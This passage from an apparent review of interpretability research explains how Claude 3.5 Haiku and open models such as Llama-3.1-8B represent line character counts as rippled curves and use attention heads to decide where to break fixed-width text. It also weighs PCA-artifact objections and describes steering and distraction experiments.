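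More dimensions or a narrower zone of attraction make the curve bend more and ring more strongly. With many points and a very narrow zone, the curve would come close to filling the space. In three dimensions it looks like the seam of a baseball, although the simulation can get stuck there because a curve on an ordinary sphere easily runs into itself. The researchers avoided this by starting with a wide zone, waiting until the points formed a great circle, and then narrowing the zone.

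The simulation shows that ripples arise naturally when ordered points are packed into a small space. It doesn't show that training a language model works like the simulated forces, which the researchers chose. The simulated curves also don't generally have the sliding property. The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku does, so crowding alone doesn't explain that curve. Another likely reason is that the model has to compare one count with another.

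Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal in the title of this part of their study, which is true in a limited sense. The truncated series is the closest approximation, in squared error, to a given pattern of similarities between counts. But the researchers assume the pattern, in which each count resembles only its neighbours, and a different pattern might suit the model better.

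### Separate features or one continuous curve

The ten crosscoder features and the curve describe the same count, with the features as landmarks along the curve. Using features to describe an attention head that compares the character count with the line width requires a separate weight for every pair of a count feature and a width feature. With ten of each, that would be 100 weights for one head. Using the curve, we can say that the head rotates the counts by a small amount. Both descriptions can be correct, but the first is much harder to understand. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax" because breaking a simple object into many pieces makes the explanation more complicated than the mechanism.

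Describing the counter as a curve has a drawback too, because the researchers had to know which quantity to average over before they could draw it. They learned that from the features. Character count is easy to define and vary, but a quantity such as the formality of a text is not. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum", they used only features. They would like a method that finds curves automatically, as dictionary training finds features.

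Larger dictionaries might divide a curve ever more finely because training rewards them for approximating each activation accurately with few active features, and on a curve, an extra feature between two existing ones always improves the approximation a little. The number of features could then reflect the size of the dictionary rather than anything in the model. However, Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges with different dictionary sizes, and the similarities between the feature directions, including the ringing, were also fairly consistent.

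This answers the worry for only one curve in one model. If the start of the line anchors the features, a closed curve, such as the one for the days of the week, might behave differently because it has no start.

### Waves that PCA produces by itself

Statisticians have long known that PCA and related methods turn many kinds of ordered data into smooth waves, whatever produced the data. The curves in the plots might therefore reflect the method more than the model.

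In a well-known example from politics, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008, *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*) analysed how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 669 roll calls in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA that places items on a map according to how much they differ. The members of each party formed a horseshoe. They then showed that members evenly spaced along a single left–right line would produce this shape if the data were accurate only for differences between similar members. Along that line, the first coordinate follows a sine wave for a little over half a period and the second follows a cosine wave for about one full period, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe.

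Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, went further and studied random walks, which have almost no structure because each position is the previous one plus a random step. They proved that in a long walk through very many dimensions, the k-th principal component is a cosine wave with k half-periods and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first two components together account for about 80 per cent. Simulated walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

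Like the clock example, the proof relies on the fact that circulant matrices have waves as eigenvectors. If similarity depends mainly on how far apart two items are, PCA will produce waves. The Fourier account of the counter and the sceptical objection to it rest on the same mathematics, so a wavy plot can't be used to tell which is right.

The problem also arises in neuroscience. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA finds in smooth or slightly shifted signals that contain no oscillation. They warn that very different datasets can have similar principal components. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, describes two typical signs of the problem, which are that each component has its own frequency and that the slower components account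 for more of the variance. It argues that its networks' representations of proton number are more than an artifact because they also show structure that noise would not produce, such as a split between even and odd numbers. The character-count curve has no obvious extra structure of that kind, since a plain Fourier series already describes it well.

The objection calls into question how much one can conclude from the curve's particular shape, but not whether the count is curved. PCA only projects vectors onto new axes, and points on a line stay on a line, so PCA could not have turned a straight-line count into a curve in six dimensions.

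By the formula for random walks, three components should hold about 83 per cent of the variance and six about 91 per cent. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, six components hold 95 per cent of the variance in the averages, and in Llama-3.1-8B, only three hold 97 per cent. The models' curves are therefore more compact than a random walk, although other smooth paths could be equally compact.

Ringing is harder to dismiss, because the average response of each probe in Claude 3.5 Haiku partly recovers at distant counts, and this measurement does not involve PCA. In a long random walk, with positions measured from their average, the inner product of two positions falls as they move apart and never recovers.

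### The 155-character period

Sinii and Balagansky studied open models. They plotted the average activation for each character count on the first two principal components, measured its angle around the origin, and recorded how the angle changed from one count to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B the angle grew by an average of 1.94 degrees per character and moved in the same direction at 99.2 per cent of the steps. They also fitted a constant speed of rotation and calculated how many characters a full turn would take.

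| Model | Average turn per character | Steps in the same direction | Fitted period | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94° | 99.2% | 154.7 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.90° | 97.7% | 154.2 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −1.76° | 80.0% | 155.1 | 0.930 |
| GPT-2 | −1.82° | 57.7% | 177.1 | 0.894 |

The sign shows only whether the curve runs clockwise or anticlockwise, which is arbitrary in PCA. Sinii and Balagansky point out that the period of about 155 in the three stronger models matches the 150-character lines of their texts. This match might suggest that the curve in these models completes one turn per line, but it doesn't establish that.

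The curves never complete a full turn. At 1.94 degrees per character, Llama's curve covers about 289 degrees over the whole line. A constant rotation with a period of 154.7 characters would cover about 347 degrees, so Llama's curve must turn faster in the middle and slower at the ends.

A random walk also turns steadily in one direction. On its first two components, a walk of 150 steps follows the path (cos(πt/150), ½·cos(2πt/150)), which turns through about 233 degrees and slows towards the ends. Fitting a constant rotation to this path gives a period of about 184 characters with an R² of about 0.98. We would therefore expect the steady direction and good fit in Llama even from a random walk. Only the shorter period is different, and it means the curves in the three stronger models come closer to closing than the random walk does.

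The match between the period and the line length is also weak evidence, because the line length determines the range of counts, and PCA fits its slowest waves to whatever range it is given. If the analysis were repeated on text wrapped at 100 characters, a drop in the period to a little over 100 would show that it reflects the choice of texts, while a period still near 155 would more likely be a property of the model.

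### Evidence from interventions and weights

The better replies to the objection don't depend on what the curve looks like. Claude 3.5 Haiku's newline predictions changed when the researchers removed or replaced the count, and an artefact of plotting could not explain that. These experiments show that the subspace and the points in it affect the model's predictions, but they are weaker evidence about the path between the points. The Llama results are also a reason for some caution about the exact shape, since Todd and colleagues got almost half of their improvement with a helix built in random directions.

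The weights of the attention heads provide another kind of evidence. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the probe vectors for character count and for line width by the QK matrices of a boundary head. Before the multiplication, the vector for each character count was most similar to the vector for the same line width. Afterwards, it was most similar to the vector for a slightly larger width, across the range, so the head responds when a line is almost full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer did not align the two sets of vectors this way.

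The model learned those matrices during training, before anyone ran PCA, so PCA could not have produced the orderly shift along the whole range. The probes still depend on the researchers' choice to train one for each count. But if the model did not use the order of the counts along the curve, we would not expect a head to shift them all by a similar amount. This shift is the strongest evidence that the model uses the count as a continuous quantity.

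### Similar curves for other quantities

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents positions in a table much as it represents positions in a line. In a set of 20 tables, Gurnee and colleagues found some features that responded to the vertical bars in a particular row and others that responded to the bars in a particular column. On larger tables, probes for row number and column number both showed ringing, and the main components traced the baseball-seam curve from the simulation.

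Some of the earliest examples come from GPT-2, which adds a learned vector to each token to mark its place in the text. Researchers saw ringing and a rippled spiral in these vectors before anyone looked for a character counter. The vectors encode position in tokens from the start of the text, so they don't directly give the number of characters in a line.

Modell and colleagues (2025) found comparable curves for colours arranged by hue, the dates of the year and the years of the twentieth century. The curve for the years also shows dilation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that numbers can also form a helix. On a circular part of such a helix, addition becomes rotation. For example, turning the point for 3 by the angle that stands for 4 gives the point for 7.

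These examples suggest that models often represent ordered quantities as curves, but not all of them are independent evidence for the capacity argument. A model has enough dimensions to give each of the seven days of the week its own direction, yet the days form a circle. Recent work traces such shapes to the statistics of the training text, in which neighbouring days appear in similar contexts. The two explanations are compatible, because the text may determine which values should be similar while the limited number of dimensions adds the ripples.

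Such familiar quantities make it easier to test whether the path between the points matters. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

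The model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday along the curve from Monday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. The researchers measured how far the output probabilities deviated from those the model produces without intervention. The total deviation for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 on the straight path. For ages, it was 5.21 along the curve and 13.49 on the straight path. Averaged over the four tasks, the deviation was 2.8 times as large on the straight path.

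This comparison favours the curve by design, because the curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday and the straight path does not. So Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, by specifying a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found lay closer to the curve than the straight path did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. The search was not completely independent, because it took place within a subspace of the one used to fit the curve, but its goal did not require the result to follow the curve.

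*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for how a language model represents the mean of a normal distribution. Steering the model in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made its predictions around 500 spread too widely, while steering along the curve kept the spread close to the correct value.

The same comparison would be informative for character counts. One could move the activation halfway along a straight line from the average for 20 characters to the average for 100. If the counter is curved, this midpoint lies off the curve, so Claude 3.5 Haiku should not reliably break the line there as it does at 60 characters. Character counts suit this experiment because their values and order are known. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing methods of steering along a curve need labelled averages and a cyclic or sequential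 order chosen beforehand, and proposes a method that works without labelled averages.

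## How attention heads add up the characters

Claude 3.5 Haiku's input doesn't include the line character count, but the count can be read from the model's activations after the first few layers. An attention head outputs a weighted average, so it can't simply add up the lengths of the tokens in a line. Gurnee and colleagues found that certain heads instead use the last newline as a reference point. Several heads in layer 0, the first layer, each contribute a rough estimate of the count. Together these give a better estimate, which heads in layer 1 refine. The researchers call this the most complicated mechanism in their study.

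### Token lengths in the embedding

The process starts with the embedding, a table of starting vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens of the same length, for lengths from 1 to 14 characters, and applied PCA to the averages. The first three components account for 70 per cent of the variance. The lengths form a roughly circular pattern in the first two components and oscillate in the third, much like the curves for longer counts.

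Gurnee and colleagues also found layer 0 features that respond to short, medium and long words. The features' ranges overlap, so some tokens activate both the medium and the long feature. Some common tokens activate none of them, and the researchers suspect that the length of such a token is partly absorbed into a feature that responds only to that token.

The circular pattern doesn't prove that the embedding stores length as a separate property. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) notes that long and short tokens also differ in other ways. A ten-character token is much more likely to contain an "e" than a three-character one, and short words are often common function words. An embedding that held only spelling, frequency and grammar would still give different averages for different lengths.

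Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Character Information in Language Models* that the 16 open models they tested assemble a word's length when asked for it and don't store it with the word. They probed for the length of English words of three to nine letters, using the activations at the word's own tokens in a sentence that contained no question about its length. They compared the probe with a baseline predictor that was given only which letters occur in the word. The probe's accuracy was 0.3 percentage points above the baseline at the word's last token, and 4.8 points below it when they averaged over all the word's tokens. When the researchers asked for the length in a prompt with three worked examples, a probe at the point of the answer was 38 points more accurate than the baseline.

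This conflicts less with the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku than it seems to. A word with seven different letters must have at least seven letters, so the baseline is strong, and the probe could recover a good deal of length information without beating it. Acharya and colleagues also studied whole words, which may consist of several tokens, whereas a line counter needs the length of each token. Their result does not rule out that a token's length is available mainly through its spelling.

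Counting depends more on whether the heads respond to token length than on how the embedding stores it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by passing the average embedding for each token length through a head's OV matrix, which determines what the head copies, and comparing the result with the probe vectors for the line character count. The result aligned more with low counts for short tokens and with high counts for long ones, switching at about four characters, close to the average token length.

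### A counter made from a single head

Gurnee and colleagues explain the role of the newline with a toy model. At the start of a line, a head gives all its attention to the last newline. Each token written since then takes a fixed share α of that attention, so after j tokens the newline keeps 1 − αj. The newline contributes nothing to the output, while each token contributes a vector in one fixed direction, with a length proportional to its number of characters. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓ_j are the token lengths, the size of the output is

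α · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_j)

which is the line character count multiplied by a constant. The head still computes an average, but the newline fills the places of the tokens that are not there yet, and each of those places counts as zero.

If every word in the aluminum line forms one token with the space before it, the tokens of "element with atomic number 13, also called" have 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters. With α = 1/20, these eight tokens take 40 per cent of the attention and leave 60 per cent on the newline. The output is 42/20 = 2.1. Eight tokens of four characters each would give 32/20 = 1.6, so the head's output can differ between lines with the same number of tokens.

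The toy model works only up to 1/α tokens, here 20, because by then the attention on the newline has fallen to zero. It also assumes that each token gets a constant share of attention, but with fixed scores, softmax shrinks each share as tokens are added. If the newline always had 20 times the weight of a token, the tokens would together get half of the attention after 20 tokens and only two thirds after 40. The output would grow more and more slowly, and the lengths of long lines would become hard to tell apart.

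### A counting head in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The real heads also attend to the newline by default, but each starts to shift its attention away at a different point in the line. Gurnee and colleagues describe each head with two numbers, s and r. The head attends only to the newline for the first s tokens of the line, then spreads its attention over at most r earlier tokens.

The head's output depends on how much of its attention is still on the newline. If all its attention is there, the line can have at most about s tokens, and the head favours character counts near 4s, since tokens average about 4 characters. If none is there, the line must have at least s + r tokens, and the head favours counts near 4(s + r). The head then adjusts its output upwards if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and downwards if they are shorter.

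The following illustration uses s = 4 and r = 8. These are convenient numbers, not measurements of a particular head. Let a be the share of attention on the newline, falling evenly from 1 at the fourth token to 0 at the twelfth, and let m be the average length of the other tokens the head attends to. A simple version of the estimate is

a · 4s + (1 − a) · [4(s + r) + r(m − 4)]

The table applies it to two tokens of the aluminum line and to the twentieth token of a longer line of five-character tokens.

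| Token | Attention on the newline | Estimate before correction | Correction for length | Final estimate | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (" atomic") | 100% | 16 | 0 | 16 | 19 |
| Eighth (" called") | 50% | 32 | +5 | 37 | 42 |
| Twentieth | 0% | 48 | +8 | 56 | 100 |

The estimate is useful only between the fourth and twelfth tokens, where its uncorrected value is exactly four times the number of tokens. Before that range, the estimate is the same for every token. The first four tokens of the aluminum line end at characters 7, 12, 19 and 26, but the estimate is 16 for all of them. After the twelfth token, the head covers only the last eight tokens, so its estimate stays near 50 however long the line gets.

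The researchers describe one real head of this kind in detail, head 1 of layer 0. It attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over roughly the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it favours counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. Once it stops attending to the newline, it favours a count of about 40, or about eight tokens of five characters each. Tokens shorter than four characters make it favour counts of 10 to 35 and suppress counts above 40, while tokens of five or more characters do the opposite. When it divides its attention between the newline and other tokens, its output lies between these cases.

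The default of 40 is lower than the 48 in the illustration, so the formula gives only the general form of the calculation. It also leaves out the fact that most of the counting heads attend more to longer tokens, which means token length affects where they attend as well as what they copy.

### How straight outputs add up to a curve

A head that is informative over about eight tokens can't cover a line of 150 characters, which has around 33 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore needs several heads whose attention shifts away from the newline at different points in the line. Using several heads also gives the model's representation of the count its curved shape.

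On its own, each important layer 0 head produces outputs that lie almost along a ray. The formula for attention explains this. If n is the vector that the head copies from the newline and t is the average of what it copies from the other tokens, its output is

a·n + (1 − a)·t

As a falls from 1 to 0, the output moves in a straight line from n to t. The vector t varies somewhat with token lengths, but in head 1 this variation favours low or high counts in much the same way as the switch away from the newline, so it mostly moves the output along the same line.

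Suppose three heads' outputs move along perpendicular directions, each from 0 to 1. The first moves during tokens 1 to 10, the second during 11 to 20 and the third during 21 to 30. Their sum goes from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1). This path has two right-angled bends, although each head's output moves in a straight line. If the ranges overlap, the corners become rounder. If all three outputs moved over the same range, their sum would go straight from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so adding heads produces a curve only when they have different offsets.

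The sum also gives a more precise estimate than any single head. Gurnee and colleagues compare a single head's work to classification, because the head raises the scores of a range of counts and lowers others. A head that switches early may show only that a line has more than 12 tokens, while a head that switches late may show only that it has fewer than 20. When the model adds their outputs, the counts that fit both ranges get the highest scores.

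To measure how well this works, the researchers compared the summed output of the heads with the probe vector for each count from 1 to 150 and took the best match as the estimate. The R² was 0.93 for five layer 0 heads and 0.97 for eleven heads from the first two layers. The counts have an estimated standard deviation of about 33 characters, so the typical errors are about 9 and 6 characters, respectively.

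These figures alone don't show that the heads count characters, because counting tokens would be about as accurate. In text of these widths, the average line character count is about 41, or nine tokens. If token lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5 characters, which is a guess, multiplying the number of tokens by their average length would give a typical error of 2.5 × √9 = 7.5 characters and an R² of about 0.95. The better evidence that the heads correct for token length comes from their OV matrices and their tendency to attend to longer tokens. The linear probe's R² of 0.985 after layer 1 would also be hard to reach by counting tokens, unless token lengths varied much less than assumed here.

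### What layer 1 adds

The layer 1 heads work similarly and also respond to token length, but the vectors they read already contain layer 0's first estimate of the count. At "called", for instance, a layer 1 head can use the estimates that layer 0 wrote at "also" and "number", as well as the lengths of those tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues checked this in the weights by passing the layer 0 count vectors through the OV matrices of the layer 1 heads and comparing the results with the layer 1 count vectors. They found that the heads turn the layer 0 estimates into new ones. The heads' outputs are curves, unlike the rays in layer 0, because the vectors they copy already lie on a curve. Adding these outputs produces a curve that bends more, which makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart.

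Repeating the estimate in a second layer partly makes up for the lack of a running total. Some error remains because estimates at neighbouring tokens rely on many of the same token lengths, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

The model seems to measure line width in a similar way, by counting the characters between one newline and the next. Some of the heads involved are different, probably because the current token is a newline and the head must attend to the previous newline instead. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest line, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

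### Evidence from other models

No one has yet traced the counting heads in a large open model. Sinii and Balagansky didn't analyse attention heads, but in every model they probed, the count was clearest in a layer beyond the first two. Their results are consistent with a version of the algorithm spread over more layers, but they don't show that one exists. Todd and colleagues tested the count's effect in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 5, after several layers of heads could have contributed to it.

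Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to break lines at one fixed width. The counting curve emerged fairly abruptly, at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the counting subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve formed. During this transition, the attention weights changed in only a few directions, as one would expect if each head contributes something close to a ray. The match is suggestive, but a different algorithm could also produce such low-rank changes.

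Other counts that depend on several tokens don't always produce such a clean curve. Bassi and Tomar examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. They found clean curves where the quantity could be computed from the identity of a token. Where the model had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The line character count is an exception, since it depends on every token in the line but still forms a clean curve. One possible reason is that fixed-width text is common in training data and gives the model frequent practice at this sum.

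### A visual illusion for a language model

The experiments that removed or replaced the count intervened after the attention heads had computed it. Gurnee and colleagues changed the text to disturb the heads themselves. They first examined these heads in a wider range of documents and found that some that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline attended instead to the string "@@".

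This string is a marker in the listings of code changes produced by git, a program that records versions of files. The text that counts toward a line's length may begin after the marker, so it makes sense for a head to start counting there. The marker has no such meaning in ordinary prose, so if the heads still start counting from it, doing so should disrupt the model's estimate of line length.

The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. In the original prompt, the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. The marker split the heads' attention between the previous newline and "@@" and disrupted the newline prediction. The researchers liken this to visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks, though they don't claim that the two work in the same way.

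It is unclear how the distraction leads to the missing newline. The attention patterns shown are for heads that attend back from a newline, where the model stores the width of the line just finished. Counting from the marker would make that line seem too short, which should normally lead to earlier breaks. Perhaps the mistaken width is so far below the current count that the heads that detect the end of the line no longer respond, or the marker also disturbs the count for the current line.

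The researchers tested whether any meaningless string would confuse the model by placing 180 two-character strings in the same positions, half of which repeated one character, such as "@@". Most strings changed the probability of a newline moderately but left it as the most likely next token, and repeated characters had no clearly different effect from mixed pairs. A few strings disrupted the prediction much more, including ">>", "}}" and "||". Most of these appear in code or serve as separators.

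Strings that drew the counting heads' attention further from its usual target tended to affect the newline prediction more. This correlation supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't establish that the shift in attention caused the wrong prediction. A code separator may also lead the model to treat the text as code, which could change which word it expects next or whether it expects fixed-width lines. The string could then lower the newline's probability even if distracting the heads had no effect on it. The comparison also used variations of only one prompt.

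A more direct test would keep "@@" in the text but restore the heads' original attention weights. If the newline prediction recovered, the shift in attention must have caused the error. Forcing the heads to attend to the same position in the unaltered prompt would test whether the shift alone can produce the error.

A second experiment more specifically supports the idea that the model counts from the marker. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model which of two pieces of text was shorter, and inserting "@@" into one of them changed the answer. The effect held when they swapped the order of the options. However, when the part after the marker was longer than the other text, the model chose the other text as shorter. If the marker only made the model treat the text as code, that would not explain why the answer depends on that part's length.

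## How the model senses the end of the line and decides to break it

To use its character count, Claude 3.5 Haiku first has to compare it with the line width to find how many characters remain, because 42 characters nearly fill a 50-character line but only about half of an 80-character one. It then has to compare the characters remaining with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues explain the first comparison down to the weights of individual attention heads, but their account of the second is simpler and less complete.

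### The line width at the newline tokens

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the line width at newline tokens. Features at these tokens respond to the length of the line that just ended, counted from the previous newline. Like the position features, each covers a range of lengths, and neighbouring ranges overlap. Gurnee and colleagues hadn't expected the model to represent the width only at newlines, which is another reason their first attempts with probes went badly.

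The other tokens don't need to store the line width, because an attention head can look it up at an earlier newline. At "called" in the aluminum line, for example, a head can compare the count at that token with the length stored at the newline.

The length of a finished line is only a rough guide to the width, since most lines stop a few characters short. The model could get a better estimate by combining the lengths of several earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether it uses the longest line so far or a moving average that favours recent lines. The table applies both methods to the Gettysburg Address at a width of 40. The moving average adds half the latest length to half the previous estimate.

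| Lines read | Length of the latest line | Longest line | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| 3 | 39 | 40 | 38 |
| 4 | 37 | 40 | 37.5 |

The length of the longest line so far never exceeds the width and can only get closer to it as the text goes on. The average line length stays a few characters too low, although a model could learn to add the typical shortfall. After one line, both estimates are 34 characters. A model that used 34 as the width would break the second line before "continent,", at 29 characters, although the word fits within the actual width.

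The model should therefore break lines too early when it has processed little of the text. Llama-3.1-8B shows this pattern. Todd and colleagues report an average error of 32.9 characters after only one to three lines, compared with 13.5 overall. But a low estimate of the width probably explains only part of this. Some of Llama's breaks came 40 to more than 100 characters too early, while a wrapped line of prose rarely stops more than ten or fifteen characters short. In those cases, the model may not have detected that the text was fixed-width, or may have predicted the end of a paragraph. The test also can't record late breaks, because the text itself starts a new line when it reaches the limit.

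Todd and colleagues trained two adapters. The one trained on the text itself reduced the error after one to three lines from 32.9 to 6.8 characters. The other, trained only to improve the character count, came within about 0.4 characters of the first adapter's error when there were five or more earlier lines, but did clearly worse with fewer. When the width is well established, a better count therefore seems to provide most of the improvement that training can achieve. With only a line or two to go on, the model also has to learn something else, perhaps how much to trust a single line.

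### Comparing two counts by rotation

Boundary heads compare the character count with the line width. The current token's query contains the count, and the newline's key contains the width. The head attends strongly to the newline when the two match.

The query and key matrices of a boundary head match each count with a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues measured this match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for a count and a width have a similarity of at most about 0.25. Multiplying the vectors by the two matrices raises the similarity of the best matches to almost 1.

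A version in two dimensions shows how this works. Place the counts on a circle at intervals of 2.4 degrees, so that 150 characters make a full turn, and do the same with the widths:

u_i = (cos 2.4°i, sin 2.4°i) and v_k = (cos 2.4°k, sin 2.4°k)

The inner product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so u_i · v_k = cos(2.4°·(i − k)), which is highest when i = k. A head with these scores would respond most strongly when the line was already full, which is too late to be very useful.

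Now rotate all the count vectors forward by the angle that corresponds to ε characters. The score becomes

cos(2.4°·(i + ε − k))

and is highest when i = k − ε. If k = 50 and ε = 5, the rotation is 12 degrees and the score peaks at character 45.

The table gives the score at several points in a line of width 50. For comparison, the second column shows what the head would compute if each quantity were a single number. The last column uses the path that goes round three circles once, twice and three times, with rotations of 12, 24 and 36 degrees, and averages the three cosines.

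| Character count i | Product i · 50 | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,250 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 35 | 1,750 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 45 | 2,250 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The product only grows, so no fixed threshold marks the end of the line at every width. The rotation works at any width because its angle depends only on ε. At a width of 80, the same head peaks at character 75.

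One circle gives a very broad peak, and additional circles narrow it. Softmax narrows it further by turning differences between scores into ratios between attention weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the head multiplies its scores by 20. With three circles, the newline's weight relative to the other tokens is then about seven times as large at character 45 as at character 40, compared with about one and a half times with one circle. According to Gurnee and colleagues, softmax also limits the harm from the secondary peaks caused by ringing, since a slightly raised score still leads to little attention.

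The rotation determines only when the head attends to the separator. The OV part determines what the head copies from there, so the same head can also detect when a double newline or a vertical bar is approaching.

### Why the model needs several boundary heads

A boundary head's response rises as the end of the line approaches, peaks and then falls, so it has roughly the same strength at two distances from the end. Gurnee and colleagues describe a head whose output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. That output alone is not enough to determine whether a ten-character word would fit.

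A second head with a different offset removes the ambiguity. For example, one head's response might peak with 11 characters remaining and the other's with 5, each falling linearly from 1 at its peak to 0 when 12 characters away.

| Characters remaining | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 17 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first head's response is the same at 5 and 17, but the pair of responses is different at every distance in the table.

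After discovering one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there must be others, and found them. Several layers have a set of these heads, usually about three. To measure what each head contributes, the researchers trained probes for the number of characters remaining. In one set, the first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain. Where one head's output hardly changes, another's does, so the sum of their outputs distinguishes all these distances about equally well.

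Each head's output lies almost along a line, for the same reason as in the counting heads of layer 0, but the sum of the three outputs traces a curve in the two-dimensional space that holds 92 per cent of the variance for characters remaining. Other features become active at particular points along this curve. The researchers compare them with boundary cells in the brain, which fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall.

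### Changing the number of characters remaining

Gurnee and colleagues tested this two-dimensional space in the same two ways as the character count. As before, removing the space mainly made the model worse at predicting newlines.

At "called", the last token of the aluminum prompt, the researchers then replaced the average activation for the true number of characters remaining, 8, with the average for another number, r. Because " aluminum." needs ten characters, a model that used this number accurately would break the line when r was 9 or less and continue it when r was 10 or more. Changing r raised or lowered the model's newline prediction.

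The earlier replacement changed the character count, which is an input to the boundary heads, while this one changes their output, the number of characters remaining. Both affect the newline, so the results support the proposed order, in which the model uses the count to work out how many characters remain, then uses that to decide whether to break the line.

However, the averages for small values of r may include some tendency to predict a newline as well as distance, because newlines are common where few characters remain. Restricting the change to two dimensions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The experiment also doesn't show whether the boundary heads are the only link between count and distance. One could test this by changing the character count while holding the boundary heads' attention fixed. If the newline prediction still changed, the count would have to affect it in some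 other way.

### Comparing the distance with the next word

The features driven by the boundary heads appear about a third of the way through the model and do not depend on the next word. With eight characters left, they are as active before " tin" as before " aluminum." A later part of the model must take the word into account.

Gurnee and colleagues found two families of features that help the model decide whether to break the line. Break predictor features are active only when the most likely next token is longer than the space remaining, and they make a newline more likely. Break suppressor features are active when that token would barely fit, and they make a newline less likely. The suppressors are probably useful because a nearly full line otherwise resembles one that is about to end.

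Some features of both kinds also make long tokens in general less likely. This helps if the model's prediction of the next word or the line break is wrong, because whatever comes next on the line must still be short enough to fit.

To see how the model could combine the space left on the line with the length of the next word, the researchers averaged activations from about 90 per cent of the way through the model. They computed one set of averages for each number of characters remaining and another for each length of the next token, both from 1 to 15. The two sets lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately.

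A simplified version shows why this arrangement is convenient. Let u and v be two perpendicular directions of length 1, r the characters remaining and ℓ the length of the next word including its space. Suppose the activation is

x = r·u + ℓ·v

The model can then subtract the remaining space r from the word's length ℓ with a single inner product, (v − u) · x = ℓ − r. For " aluminum." this gives 10 − 8 = 2, so the word is two characters too long. For " tin" it gives 4 − 8 = −4, so the word fits with four characters to spare. The points where ℓ = r form a plane that separates the words that fit from those that don't.

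If u and v were the same direction, x would contain only the sum r + ℓ. That sum is 18 both for a ten-character word with eight characters left, which doesn't fit, and for an eight-character word with ten left, which does. The directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular, but overlap makes the subtraction less reliable. With a cosine similarity of 0.9 between them, the weights would have to be about three times as large as for perpendicular directions, and they would amplify noise by the same factor.

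In Claude 3.5 Haiku's averages, a plane in three dimensions separates the combinations that require a line break from those that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied this plane to individual tokens in real text, it achieved an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen place where the line should break scores higher than a randomly chosen place where it should not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

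This is a good result for such a simple rule, but most tokens are not followed by a newline, so a rule with this score could still propose many breaks in the wrong places. Some of its errors occur because the researchers labelled each token using the word that actually followed, which the model has to guess. Others come from reducing the decision to three dimensions. The evidence for this step is weaker than for the earlier ones. The plane shows that the activations contain the information needed for the decision, and the attribution graph suggests how the model uses it, but no one has moved an activation across the plane to see whether the model then breaks the line.

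### The aluminum line from beginning to end

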